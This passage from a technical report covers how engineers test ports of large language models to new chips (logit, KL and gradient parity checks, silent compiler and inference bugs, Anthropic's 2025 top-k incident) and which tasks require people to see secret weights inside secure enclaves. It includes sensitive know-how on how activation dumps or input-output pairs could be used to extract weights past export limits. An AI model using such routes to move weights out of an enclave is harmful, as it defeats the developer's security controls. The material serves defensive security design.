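AWS's cosine limit is loose enough to allow the cosine similarity of 0.976 that Huawei reports at one position in a faulty port. The KL divergence at that position was 19.457, which means that if the reference was nearly certain of one token, the port gave that token a probability of about four in a billion. A 50% threshold for top-1 agreement is also loose. With teacher forcing, a correct port should disagree with the reference only at near ties, which Cooper and colleagues found at about 1% of tokens. AWS's procedure therefore relies on the R-ratio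 and the KL limit to detect most of the subtler bugs.

AWS's vLLM test sets tighter error limits for the highest logits, which matter most for choosing a token. *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* allows a relative error of up to 1.1% for the five highest logits, 2% for the top 50, 3% for the top 1,000, and 5% for the whole vocabulary. A port that exceeds these limits can still pass if its σ-ratio over all prompts is at most 1.0 or its BC is at least 0.99. The extra limits on the largest error apply to single modules and don't affect whether the port passes this test. A few very wrong logits could therefore go undetected among thousands of ordinary errors.

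AWS stores the reference logits and reuses them in later tests, since they don't change when engineers alter the port. AWS's *Accuracy Debugging Design* describes a fixed set of prompts, stored with the code, that its automated test system runs as a regular check. Engineers then need to make new decisions only if the test fails.

### Tracing a failure and checking benchmarks

Sometimes every module passes but the whole model fails. AWS usually attributes this to the compiler fusing operations or choosing kernels that behave differently. It doesn't count this as a porting bug, and asks users to report it with the compiled files and test results. The cause may also be a module that nobody matched in stage 0, or one that runs different code on the chip.

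The position of the first wrong token helps engineers find the cause of an error. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then generates one token at a time (decoding). AWS's *Debugging accuracy issues* says that an error at the first new token points to prefill, so engineers should check the loaded weights, the embeddings and the attention calculation. If the first token is right and later ones are wrong, the likely causes are the KV cache, the attention code used in decoding, or the position encoding. Errors that appear only at particular positions suggest a problem with the position encoding or with the mask that controls which tokens can attend to each other.

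AWS recommends first checking that both versions of the model turn the prompt into the same tokens. A token mismatch looks like a numerical fault but isn't caused by the chip.

In stage 7, engineers run the port and the reference on standard tests such as GSM8K, and the port may score at most 2 percentage points lower on each. AWS's example uses 200 questions per test, so the port can answer up to four fewer correctly. If rounding changes ten answers on a test, and each is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a correct port will still fail that test by chance about 5% of the time. If only the mathematics and reasoning scores fall, AWS suspects a calculation that is sensitive to precision and sends the port back to stage 4. If all scores fall, the port goes back to stage 2.

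The procedure covers only models that predict a next token. Other models turn a text into an embedding, a single list of numbers used for tasks such as search. For embedding models, AWS requires a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the port's embedding and the reference's. It also compares embeddings of unrelated texts, because a faulty port might give nearly the same embedding for every text. Unrelated texts should score far lower, around 0.3.

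### What the tools record

The tools differ in how much data they save. Modular's sample script sends three prompts to MAX and to a PyTorch reference and captures the logits for five tokens after each. It keeps the logits in memory and prints only four numbers per prompt. In the sample output, the highest KL divergence is 0.0022, below the limit of 0.01. Like AWS's, the script uses teacher forcing, but it feeds the port's tokens to the reference instead of the reverse. Modular recommends checking both the average and the maximum KL divergence. If only the maximum is high, the fault is at one position, while a high average points to a systematic difference.

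Huawei's tools write more to disk. Engineers first fix the random seed and turn on deterministic computation. They can then save the reference's logits from two runs and compare them to confirm that the results are repeatable. Next they save the port's logits on the Ascend chip and compare them with the reference's, token by token. If every token passes but the text is still wrong, the fault is in the settings or code that choose a token from the logits. Otherwise, engineers take the first token that failed and compare the two versions across the whole network at that token. In Huawei's example this was token 3, which had a KL divergence of 19.457.

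To compare the whole network, the tool saves every layer's intermediate tensors and a description of the model's structure. Huawei's *Accuracy Debugging* uses the same method to compare a quantized model with the original. Engineers can choose to save tensors only for certain tokens.

| Tool | What it records | Type of data |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's benchmark stage | Test scores | Scalars |
| Modular's script | Logits in memory, four printed numbers per prompt | Logits, reduced to scalars |
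| AWS's logit validation | Files with the reference's and the port's logits | Logits |
| AWS's KV cache analysis | Comparison of keys and values by layer and position | Activations |
| Huawei's dump tool | Logits, or the tensors of every layer, and the model's structure | Logits or activations |
| TTrace | Activations, gradients and updated weights | Activations and weights |

A test score takes up a few bytes, while the logits for one position of Llama 3.2 1B, with its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, take up about half a megabyte in FP32. A program can calculate any of the measures above before it saves anything, so a test that only has to pass or fail a port doesn't need to output the logits. Engineers want the logits when a test fails and they have to find out why.

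### Testing a port that trains models

A port used for training also has to compute the right gradients and update the weights correctly. *Comparing the Model Precision with that of Megatron-LM*, from Huawei's MindSpore training framework, describes a basic check. Engineers give MindSpore and Megatron-LM the same settings, data and starting weights, then compare three logged numbers at each step: the loss (the error of the model's predictions), the learning rate, and the overall size of the gradient.

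Matching the set-up takes care because MindSpore's table of equivalent settings has well over a hundred rows, and some settings exist in only one of the programs. MindSpore's logged loss includes an extra term that Megatron-LM reports separately, so the raw numbers can differ even when nothing is wrong. MindSpore gives no threshold for any of the three and has since deprecated the guide.

The same random seed can produce different starting weights on different generations of chips, because PyTorch's random number generator can behave differently on each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a team trained its models on several generations of hardware, recommends generating the starting weights on a CPU. The team also tested each new kernel against a PyTorch reference, using inputs of the same shapes as in its models and including some extreme values.

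The first loss is worth comparing because both versions still have the same weights. Rhyner and colleagues found that ordinary training on AMD and Nvidia chips gave different losses from the first step, so an exact match isn't expected on different chips, but a large gap reveals a serious fault immediately. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training programs. In one program, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mistakenly transposed a square matrix in each of the 32 experts. The first loss was 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell as training continued and the run passed the checks for stable training, so the shape of the loss curve alone would not have revealed the error.

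Smaller faults can take a long time to appear in the loss. Jiang and colleagues studied a faulty embedding module that took 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to change the loss by 3%. TTrace found the fault in 54 seconds by comparing activations and gradients after a single training step. To set its thresholds, it runs the reference twice, adding a tiny random change to the input the second time, and measures how much each tensor changes. In the two cases that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the bugs produced errors about 100 times the size of a BF16 rounding step, while errors in correct programs stayed within a few rounding steps. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs in their collection and found three new ones in NVIDIA's training software.

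Wen and colleagues also compare gradients after one step. They divide the weights into groups, such as attention or experts, and compute a relative error for each:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the gradient from the program under test, and g_ref is the gradient from the model's own released code, running in FP32 on an ordinary processor. They also measure noise in two ways, as the difference between two identical runs and as the difference between the reference in BF16 and in FP32. A group fails if s is more than four times the larger difference. For example, if the differences are 0.002 and 0.010, the limit is 0.040. One bug they found multiplied the gradient of certain DeepSeek-V4-Flash weights by eight, which gives s = 7 for those weights alone.

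The limit of four times the noise leaves little room on either side. In tests of three models, correct programs reached 3.44 times the noise, and the mildest fault that the check caught reached 4.35 times. That second figure doesn't show how many smaller faults passed. To save memory, the check uses only the first layers of a model, enough to include every type of layer. The tests all ran on Nvidia chips, but the reference doesn't depend on the chip, so engineers could use the same method for a port to another company's hardware.

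Comparisons over many steps are harder because the weights of two correct runs diverge. A rounding difference in one step slightly changes the weights, which changes the gradients in the next step, and so on. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They trained both on the same data in the same order, with all randomness removed. When they made the change early in training, altering a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. The effect weakened quickly when they made the change later. Moving to another chip changes the rounding throughout the model at every step, so engineers can't expect the final weights to match.

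Networks that had already been trained were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Engineers may therefore get a clearer comparison by starting from an existing checkpoint instead of random weights. They can also check whether the gap between the two programs' losses varies around zero, as it should if both programs are correct. A gap that stays on one side of zero suggests a fault.

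For longer runs, developers often only limit how far the final loss can differ from a baseline. *TrainBridge* (2026) describes an AI system that speeds up training programs on Huawei's Ascend chips. In one test, it trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps and required the final loss to be within 0.01 of the unoptimized version's. But the baseline was the first version of the Ascend port, so a bug already in that version would have passed.

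*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of research code that AI agents moved to Google's chips, concludes that no universal tolerance can reliably separate rounding from defects. It reports the differences in final loss and scores without setting a pass mark, and separately checks whether the original paper's main claim still holds on the new chip. A fixed pipeline does need a pass mark, so somebody has to choose its limits in advance, preferably by measuring the noise for each model, as AWS and Amazon do.

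## What do parity tests miss?

A parity test compares a port with its reference on a few prompts and in a few configurations. It can miss faults that appear only under other conditions, and faults no larger than ordinary rounding error. In 2025, three bugs of the first kind lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude for weeks.

### Anthropic's incidents of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and holds all three versions to what it calls "strict equivalence standards". In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem, which found three overlapping bugs:

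| Bug | Models affected | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 to September 2 |
| The TPU compiler produced faulty code for approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

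The first two were configuration errors. The third began with number formats. A model usually draws its next token at random from the most likely candidates, so the program must first find them among perhaps 100,000 tokens or more. Approximate top-k does this quickly, with a small risk of missing a candidate.

According to Anthropic's postmortem, Claude computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector unit works natively in FP32, and the compiler moved some steps to FP32 for speed. Steps that should have agreed on the most likely token therefore used slightly different numbers. In a simplified example, the highest probability is 0.3017 in FP32, which BF16 rounds to 0.3008. If one step sets 0.3017 as the minimum for keeping a token and the next compares the BF16 values with it, the program discards the most likely token.

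In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to remove a mismatch in precision, and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the compiler's approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The operation's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on.

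Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the problem. Willison's (2025) blog post on the incidents quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives full credit if the model corrects itself. Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The engineers couldn't look at the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

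Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved more of the calculation to FP32. InfoQ reports that it also promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noted that the plan relied on evaluations and apparently lacked unit tests, which check a single operation.

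A unit test might well have caught this bug. Roune, who led the software for Google's TPUv3, wrote that approximate top-k was a new operation that evidently hadn't been tested enough. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes a way to generate such tests from the specification of top-k alone, without the code that reproduces the bug. The specification is simple, since a slower program can sort the same scores to find which tokens should come first. The scores can be random numbers, so the test doesn't need Claude's weights.

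### Faults as small as a rounding step

A test with a tolerance also can't detect a fault that changes each number no more than rounding does. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) studied such faults in models quantized to INT8, which stores weights and activations as 8-bit integers with separate scales. A kernel multiplies the integers, adds the products, multiplies the total by an activation scale and a weight scale, and rounds the result to BF16.

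The addition can't cause two kernels to produce different results, because integer addition is exact in any order unless it overflows. In Chen's smaller model, the largest possible product was 16,256 and the longest sum had 12,288 products, so no total could exceed 200 million. A 32-bit integer can hold about ten times that.

The scaling does involve rounding. In decimal arithmetic with two significant digits, for example:

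- (29 × 0.13) × 0.17 = 3.8 × 0.17 = 0.65
- 29 × (0.13 × 0.17) = 29 × 0.022 = 0.64

Chen ran a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM on one GPU and changed only the kernel. None of the 64 answers matched between the two kernels, although each kernel reproduced its own output exactly in repeated runs. Chen then gave both kernels identical inputs from each of 196 layers. The outputs differed in 188 layers, but only in about five values per million and never by more than one BF16 step. These differences still changed the top token at 4.7% of positions under teacher forcing, mostly where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

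Computations in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, cannot rely on exact addition. In a comparison of two other kernels, the share of outputs that differed rose from 8% to 53% as the number of products in each sum grew from 512 to 32,768.

In a follow-up, Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, inserted known faults into the calculation to find out which ones a set of conformance checks would detect. Five of the faults affected the scaling:

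- rounding the scales to BF16 before multiplying
- rounding to BF16 between the two multiplications
- multiplying in a different order
- cutting off the extra digits of the result instead of rounding it
- applying one of the scales before the addition

Each fault changed an output by at most one BF16 step. Two correct kernels can also differ by one step, so a stricter tolerance would reject correct kernels too. All the faults except truncation passed every check, even when Chen applied them to every output. The checks detected every case in which the two kernels received different inputs, which changed some outputs by more than 35,000 steps. Chen withdrew an earlier claim that the checks could show whether two kernels are interchangeable.

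The faults that passed are mild, and multiplying in a different order is arguably a legitimate design choice. Cutting off digits is more worrying because it always moves a number toward zero, so the errors could build up over many layers instead of cancelling. Chen inserted the faults into single layers, so the study doesn't show how much the faults would change a model's answers.

Chen's remedy is to use only powers of two as weight scales. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so it involves no rounding and the order makes no difference. Correct kernels must then agree in every bit, and the test needs no tolerance. Rounding the scales early becomes harmless, but cutting off digits still changes the result. The exact test caught the truncation in all 494 cases where it changed an output.

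With power-of-two scales, the two kernels produced identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. With the original scales, none of the prompts had matched. The switch changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only slightly, by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

The converter has to recompute the integer weights for the new scales. In the earlier study, Chen changed the scales but not the integers, which raised perplexity by 157%. The precision of the division also matters. When Chen rebuilt the original INT8 checkpoint from its BF16 weights, dividing in FP32 gave the wrong integer for 6.42% of the weights. Dividing in BF16, as the original program had done, reproduced the checkpoint exactly. If a pipeline compares two separately written quantization programs, its specification has to include arithmetic details like this.

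The remedy covers only INT8 matrix multiplication. Attention and normalization still use floating-point arithmetic, so the remedy wouldn't make a port to another company's chip bit-exact. In Chen's earlier study, SGLang and vLLM with power-of-two scales still produced different text for seven of eight prompts.

### When every module passes and the model fails

AWS's module tests run an unsplit model on an ordinary processor, so they miss faults in the Trainium compiler and in the communication between chips. Those faults can appear only when the compiled model runs on the chip. AWS's *Tutorial* adds that complex kernels may need manual inspection, even though the AI agent writes tests for them.

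The random weights in these tests can also distort the results if they are much larger or smaller than the real ones. AWS varied the weight range from 0.01 to 15 and found that the error of a BF16 matrix multiplication stayed between 0.40% and 0.49% for all but the worst 1% of outputs. But in attention, the error grew exponentially with the range, and AWS considers only 0.01 to 0.20 safe. Tests could instead use random weights with the same spread as the real ones, which would require only one number per tensor from the weight enclave.

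Compilers cause trouble because they rearrange the whole model. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed bugs, collected from two years of reports, that made compiled models give wrong results without warning. One bug prevented an OLMo language model from converging in training. About 38% of the bugs were in the translation of operations into low-level code, 34% in memory handling, and 20% in the way the compiler captured the model's structure.

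Some of these bugs appear only when a model runs repeatedly. In one example, a small program was supposed to return the next number from a list each time it ran. Six runs gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 instead of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, because the compiler had reused an outdated version of the program. A test that compared only the first result would have passed.

Li and colleagues also tried five existing tools that search for compiler bugs by running many small test programs. Together, the tools found 26 of 77 bugs and none of the 15 that involved the model's structure. The tools look for any bug in the compiler, while a parity test only has to detect those that affect one particular model, so the tools' two-thirds miss rate doesn't necessarily apply to parity tests.

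AI is making the search for compiler faults cheaper. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, May 2026) described an AI search that could cost $10,000 in an afternoon. An update four days later estimated, with very large uncertainty, that a newer model had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

### Faults that depend on the configuration

Inference programs have similar problems. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. About 31% of the causes were in the inference program's own logic, 26% in the model's code or settings, 24% in kernels, and 19% in numerical precision.

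Parity tests with short prompts can miss errors that only affect longer text. In Google's Gemma 3, many layers attend only to a "sliding window" of recent tokens. vLLM mistakenly applied the window to every layer, and accuracy on a common-sense test fell by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause. Applying the window to extra layers changes the output only when the text is longer than the window.

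Gu and colleagues reproduced 17 errors in detail. The reports linked four of them to splitting the model across chips:

| Model | Layout | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Tensor parallel | Normalization used the wrong dimension |
| Qwen 3 Reranker | Tensor parallel | The program split the final scoring layer incorrectly |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Two-way tensor parallel | Wrong arguments in the feed-forward block |
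| Qwen3.5-4B | Two pipeline stages | The second stage never loaded the output matrix |

A parity test on a single chip would probably miss all four. Jiang and colleagues found the three new bugs in NVIDIA's training software by testing combinations of data, pipeline, tensor and context parallelism, the last of which divides a long text among chips. A fixed pipeline could test many configurations automatically. For example, six batch sizes, five context lengths and four layouts would take 120 runs on each type of chip. But Anthropic's top-k fault also depended on the surrounding operations, so even a long list of configurations can't guarantee that every fault appears.

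Ekka uses the same error ratio as AWS, but with a limit of 1.5 instead of 1.2. In some settings, 1% of correct modules reached 1.41 or more, so AWS's stricter limit would sometimes reject correct code. The faulty modules had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094, well above either limit, but users had noticed and reported these faults. Smaller ones may have gone unnoticed.

### Detection rates

Studies of silent errors report very different detection rates, depending on the faults they include:

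| Study | Faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 11 known bugs in distributed training | All detected |
| Li and colleagues | 77 compiler bugs | 26 detected by five tools together |
| Gu and colleagues | 17 errors in inference programs | Cause identified in 80% of first attempts |
| *torchtest2* (2026), a set of checks on PyTorch models | 18 silent training errors | 15 outside the tool's reach |
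| *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of hardware errors in training | 1,209 deliberate corruptions in each of two small models | 71% and 63% detected |

The perfect score was measured on bugs that engineers had already found and could reproduce. Gu and colleagues also left out errors that they couldn't easily reproduce, including nine in models too large for their hardware, seven that needed particular chips, and four that needed old software versions or very specific conditions, such as a certain text length. Their 80% therefore doesn't show how well Ekka would handle the faults that are hardest to reproduce.

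*torchtest2* couldn't detect some errors, including data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs and badly seeded data loading. The tool examines a model before training starts, so it misses faults in the code around the model.

Hardware can also fail after a port has passed every test. A damaged chip may return wrong numbers without reporting an error, so *TrainSDC* checks for corruption during training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it detected 43% of the faults that corrupted ten numbers and 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps across the two models tested. Developers therefore need to keep checking while a model is in use, even if it passed an initial parity test.

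### Would access to the weights have helped?

Inspecting the weights would have helped little in finding most of these faults. Anthropic's first two bugs were in routing and server settings, and its third was in a compiler. The company published short programs that reproduce the TPU fault without Claude's weights. Its engineers lacked access to users' conversations, not to the weights. Most of the PyTorch compiler bugs also came with short programs that reproduced them, and engineers can test the scaling of INT8 numbers with made-up inputs.

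Loading errors are the clearest exception. In three of the 17 errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced, the program loaded the output matrix incorrectly, left it out on one chip, or loaded 16-bit weights without quantizing them. An engineer who inspected the tensors in memory might have noticed these errors quickly, but an automated check could also have found them by comparing each loaded tensor's hash, shape and data type with a list of expected values.

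Some other faults depend on the actual values. One of the 17 was an overflow in a kernel for a 4-bit format, which might never occur with small random weights. Finding it requires a run with realistic values. However, a program could report only the name of the tensor that overflowed and its largest value, without showing anyone the other values.

Diagnosis often requires more detail than that. Ekka saves every module's activations to disk, and an AI agent writes new code for each case to line up the two versions. The agent is given each tensor's shape and a few sample values, and can run tools that search the tensors for matches. Engineers debugging by hand often inspect activations too. A secure system therefore has to control access to activations and to newly written diagnostic code, even if nobody asks to see the weights.

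## Which of these jobs require anyone to see the weights?

Resharding, format conversion and parity testing all require a program to read the weights, but they don't normally require a person to see them. Engineers can develop most of the code on made-up weights, then use a few kilobytes of results to judge whether a run on the real weights worked. Debugging is harder to do this way because engineers don't know in advance which numbers they will want to look at.

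### Reading, seeing and exporting

"Access to the weights" can mean three things:

- *Program access*: a program loads the weights and computes with them.
- *Human access*: a person can display the weights or run code of their own choosing on them.
- *Export*: the weights leave the enclave.

An inference server has program access to the weights, but its users see only text. A courier who carries the weights on an encrypted disk from one enclave to another takes them out of the first enclave but can't read them. An engineer at a terminal inside the enclave has human access even if nothing leaves.

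Engineers usually look at weights by running their own code, and that code could also copy the rest of the model. Looking at weights is not very dangerous in itself, because at 1,000 weights per screen and one screen per second, a trillion weights would take about 32 years to view.

A program can reshard a checkpoint without anyone seeing the weights. The resharded weights can stay in the enclave with the chips that load them, and the operator has to see only error messages and hashes. For a model with 2,000 tensors, one 32-byte hash per tensor adds up to 64 kB. Any separate machines used for evaluation would also have to be inside the enclave.

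Format conversion also needs only program access. The inference file is as sensitive as the checkpoint, so the servers that load it need the same protection. If those servers are at another site, the developer has to export the file, but nobody has to read it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have such large transfers travel on encrypted physical media.

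A parity test needs program access to run the reference and the port, and it has to report a result. If the two versions run in separate enclaves, the test may also have to send the reference's logits between them.

### What engineers can test without the real weights

Many conversion errors show up in the metadata alone. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, a guide to adding models to its library, tells engineers to check that the name and shape of every tensor match, and to list any weights in the checkpoint that the new model didn't use. At roughly 100 bytes per tensor, the metadata for the 146 tensors of Llama 3.2 1B takes up about 15 kB. It contains no weights, but it isn't harmless, because it reveals much of the architecture.

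The next step is to create a dummy version of the model with random weights, run it in both the original code and the new code, and compare the outputs. Hugging Face recommends this when a model exists only as large checkpoints. If a converter swapped the gate and up matrices, the two programs would produce different outputs, so this test would catch an error that a round trip misses.

Engineers have to choose the dummy weights carefully. The initialization code in Hugging Face's guide sets normalization weights to 1 and biases (constants that a layer adds) to 0, so a converter that swapped two normalization tensors or lost a bias would pass a test with these weights. Filling every tensor with different random numbers would expose both errors.

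The guide also warns that badly written initialization code can run after the checkpoint loads and silently replace the weights with new random ones. In a dummy model, the average and spread of each tensor would hardly change, so a test has to compare individual values.

Ports need even less access during development. AWS's module tests use random weights, and only the smoke test and the last three stages need the trained weights. Engineers could therefore write and check their patches outside the enclave, then submit the finished port for a run on the trained weights.

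A substitute can have fewer layers than the model, but it should keep the full width because kernel choice depends on matrix shapes. If a trillion-parameter model has 100 equal layers, one layer takes 20 GB in BF16. A program can generate the substitute's weights from a seed, so nobody has to copy anything from the enclave.

The scale of the random numbers matters too. AWS's sample test for a single matrix uses a standard deviation of 1, well above the 0.20 that AWS considers safe for attention.

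### What random weights lack

In trained models, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. They usually appear at a single token, often the first, and barely change with the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) calls them the main obstacle to low-precision training and inference.

These outliers develop during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia, a family of nine open models with over 150 saved checkpoints each, and found no outliers at the start of training. By the end, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times in the 12-billion-parameter model. So even a trained model is a poor substitute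 if it is much smaller than the real one.

Suppose a port quantizes activations to INT8 with one scale for the whole tensor, so that the largest value becomes 127. In a random model, activations roughly follow a bell curve. For 4,096 tokens at a width of 16,384, the largest is about eight times the median, so a median activation becomes 127 / 8 ≈ 16. If the largest is instead 3,200 times the median, a median activation becomes 127 / 3,200 ≈ 0.04, which rounds to 0, as does everything below about 12 times the median. This port could pass a test on random weights and then lose nearly all the information in the real model's activations.

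Engineers can plant outliers in a substitute if they know where to put them. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports them in the outputs of shallow and middle layers, and in the inputs to the last matrix of the feed-forward block in a few shallow and deep layers. The outliers occur mostly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they first appear in the feed-forward block of the first layer in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models.

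A substitute also needs milder outliers, where one channel (a fixed position in the list of activations) has large values for many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) counted 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these channels had the extreme values.

The affected channels vary even between models with the same architecture and training data. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, and found no overlap among the three largest channels in each. This variation matters for number formats in which a block of channels shares one scale, because an outlier reduces precision throughout its block.

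Within one model, however, the three largest channels stayed the same across ten unrelated texts. A program in the enclave could therefore report their positions and sizes once per model, and engineers could use that short list of numbers to build a realistic substitute.

Training a substitute briefly would not be enough, because in the 410-million-parameter model the largest channels were barely separated from the others early in training. By the end, a 17-fold gap separated the leading group from the next channel. Some models may not need planted outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by changing the optimizer.

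*Offline Precision Pre-check in PyTorch*, from Huawei's MindStudio documentation, describes a program that tests each operation in a model on an Ascend chip and a GPU, then compares both results with a high-precision calculation on a CPU. The program can generate random inputs or use the inputs from an actual run. According to the documentation, random inputs are good enough only for rough judgments, while real ones identify faults accurately. In a secure system, engineers could use random inputs during development, and a program inside the enclave could run the final test on real ones.

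### How much data a test has to send out

Take a model with one trillion parameters, 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and test it on a text of 4,096 tokens:

| Output | Calculation | Size | Exports that add up to 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five metrics for 20 components in every layer | 5 × 20 × 100 × 4 bytes | 40 kB | 50 million |
| All logits in FP32 | 4,096 × 200,000 × 4 bytes | 3.3 GB | About 610 |
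| The output of every layer in BF16 | 4,096 × 16,384 × 100 × 2 bytes | 13.4 GB | About 150 |
| All weights in BF16 | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB | 1 |

A test rarely needs to send out all the logits. Four metrics at each of 4,096 positions, stored in 4 bytes each, take up 66 kB. The 20 highest logits at each position, with their token numbers, take up about 655 kB. These reports are tiny compared with the model, and a limit on outbound bandwidth relies on that difference in size, as Thiergart and colleagues note.

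Activations are much larger. The 13.4 GB in the table covers only the final output of each layer. Saving the outputs of all 20 components would take about 268 GB if each had the same width, more than an eighth of the model's size. For a port that trains models, a full set of BF16 gradients adds 2 TB, unless the test reduces them to one error per group of weights, as Amazon's does.

Another concern, besides size, is that a file of activations may contain weights. vLLM's *MSProbe Debugging Guide* describes a tool that can save a module's parameters alongside its inputs and outputs. An engineer with permission to save "activations" could therefore export the weights using the default file layout. Leaving out the parameters doesn't fully solve the problem, because weights can also be calculated from inputs and outputs. For a matrix with 16,384 columns, exact inputs and outputs for 16,384 sufficiently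 varied tokens are enough to calculate every number in it.

### Debugging

When a test fails, engineers usually want to look inside the model. Hugging Face recommends adding many print statements at the same points in both versions of the code, then removing them as the values turn out to match. This requires someone who can change the code and rerun it immediately, but the draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves. If finding a bug takes 20 such changes and each takes a day to approve, the search takes four working weeks instead of an afternoon.

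Developers can avoid most of this delay by using a fixed program to narrow down the fault first. AWS's script already ranks the suspect modules, and a MindStudio tool finds the first operation to produce NaN or infinity across many chips. vLLM's guide recommends finding the token where the problem appears, then collecting statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean, and saving full tensors only for the operations that look wrong. It recommends this order partly because full dumps get too large, but working this way would also reduce what has to leave an enclave.

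If the same input gives different results from run to run, the program can compare checksums. The tool in vLLM's guide can compute a four-byte checksum for each tensor, so checking 20 components in each of 100 layers would produce 8 kB of checksums per run. The first mismatch shows where the two runs diverged.

Collecting this information slows the model down. In MindStudio's *Precision Data Collection Baseline in PyTorch*, a run of a single-layer DeepSeek model on eight chips took 95 milliseconds normally, 420 milliseconds with statistics for each module, 3.6 seconds with statistics for individual operations as well, and 10.7 seconds with checksums. These delays are acceptable for a short test but not for normal service.

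The tool can also hide the fault. According to MindStudio's *msProbe*, the tool makes parts of the program wait for each other, which can mask timing errors. The behavior of Anthropic's top-k bug also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. But unrestricted inspection has the same weakness, since it relies on similar tools.

If a ranked list of suspects isn't enough, the program can release a small sample of activations. Engineers often work from samples already. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that by default shows only the first and last layers and abbreviates each tensor. For a tensor covering 589 tokens at a width of 3,584, it prints 36 of the 2.1 million numbers. In the example, this was enough to reveal a difference in the matrix that produces the keys.

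An enclave program could release 1,000 values each from the port, the BF16 reference and the FP32 reference, which total 12 kB when stored in FP32. It should choose some positions at random and some where the errors are largest, and never include parameters. A sample won't always show that a tensor's rows are in the wrong order, so the search for matching rows has to run inside the enclave on the complete tensors.

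Engineers can then try to reproduce the fault outside, using a substitute for the secret weights. They need the name of the faulty component, its shapes and settings, and the size and position of any outliers. If the fault appears in the substitute, they can inspect everything and change the code as often as they like. An open model with a similar architecture can also serve as a substitute, and it has outliers from real training. This should often work, because most of the faults in the previous section didn't depend on secret weights.

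Some faults will appear only with the real weights or at full scale, though it is unclear how many. For these, a developer could allow a supervised session inside the enclave, approved by two people and with no way to take data out. This still gives people access, which weakens the protection, but the developer would grant it for particular faults instead of permanently to everyone who works on ports.

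Unrestricted inspection is still faster, especially when nobody knows what kind of fault to look for. But engineers can get most of that advantage by inspecting a substitute model, and they lose it only when the substitute behaves differently from the real one.

| Job | Does a program read the real weights? | Does a person need to see them? | What has to leave the enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a converter | No | No | Names, shapes and number types |
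| Resharding | Yes | No | Hashes and error messages |
| Format conversion | Yes | No | Hashes, plus the encrypted file if the servers are elsewhere |
| Testing a port's modules | No | No | At most, the size and position of outliers |
| Comparing the whole model's logits | Yes | No | Metrics, typically under 100 kB |
| Running benchmarks | Yes | No | Scores |
| Comparing gradients | Yes | No | One error for each group of weights |
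| Debugging a fault that a substitute reproduces | Yes, to locate the fault | No | A list of suspects and perhaps a small sample of activations |
| Debugging a fault that only the real model shows | Yes | Sometimes | A small sample of activations, or nothing if the person works inside |

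## How would a fixed, audited conversion pipeline work?

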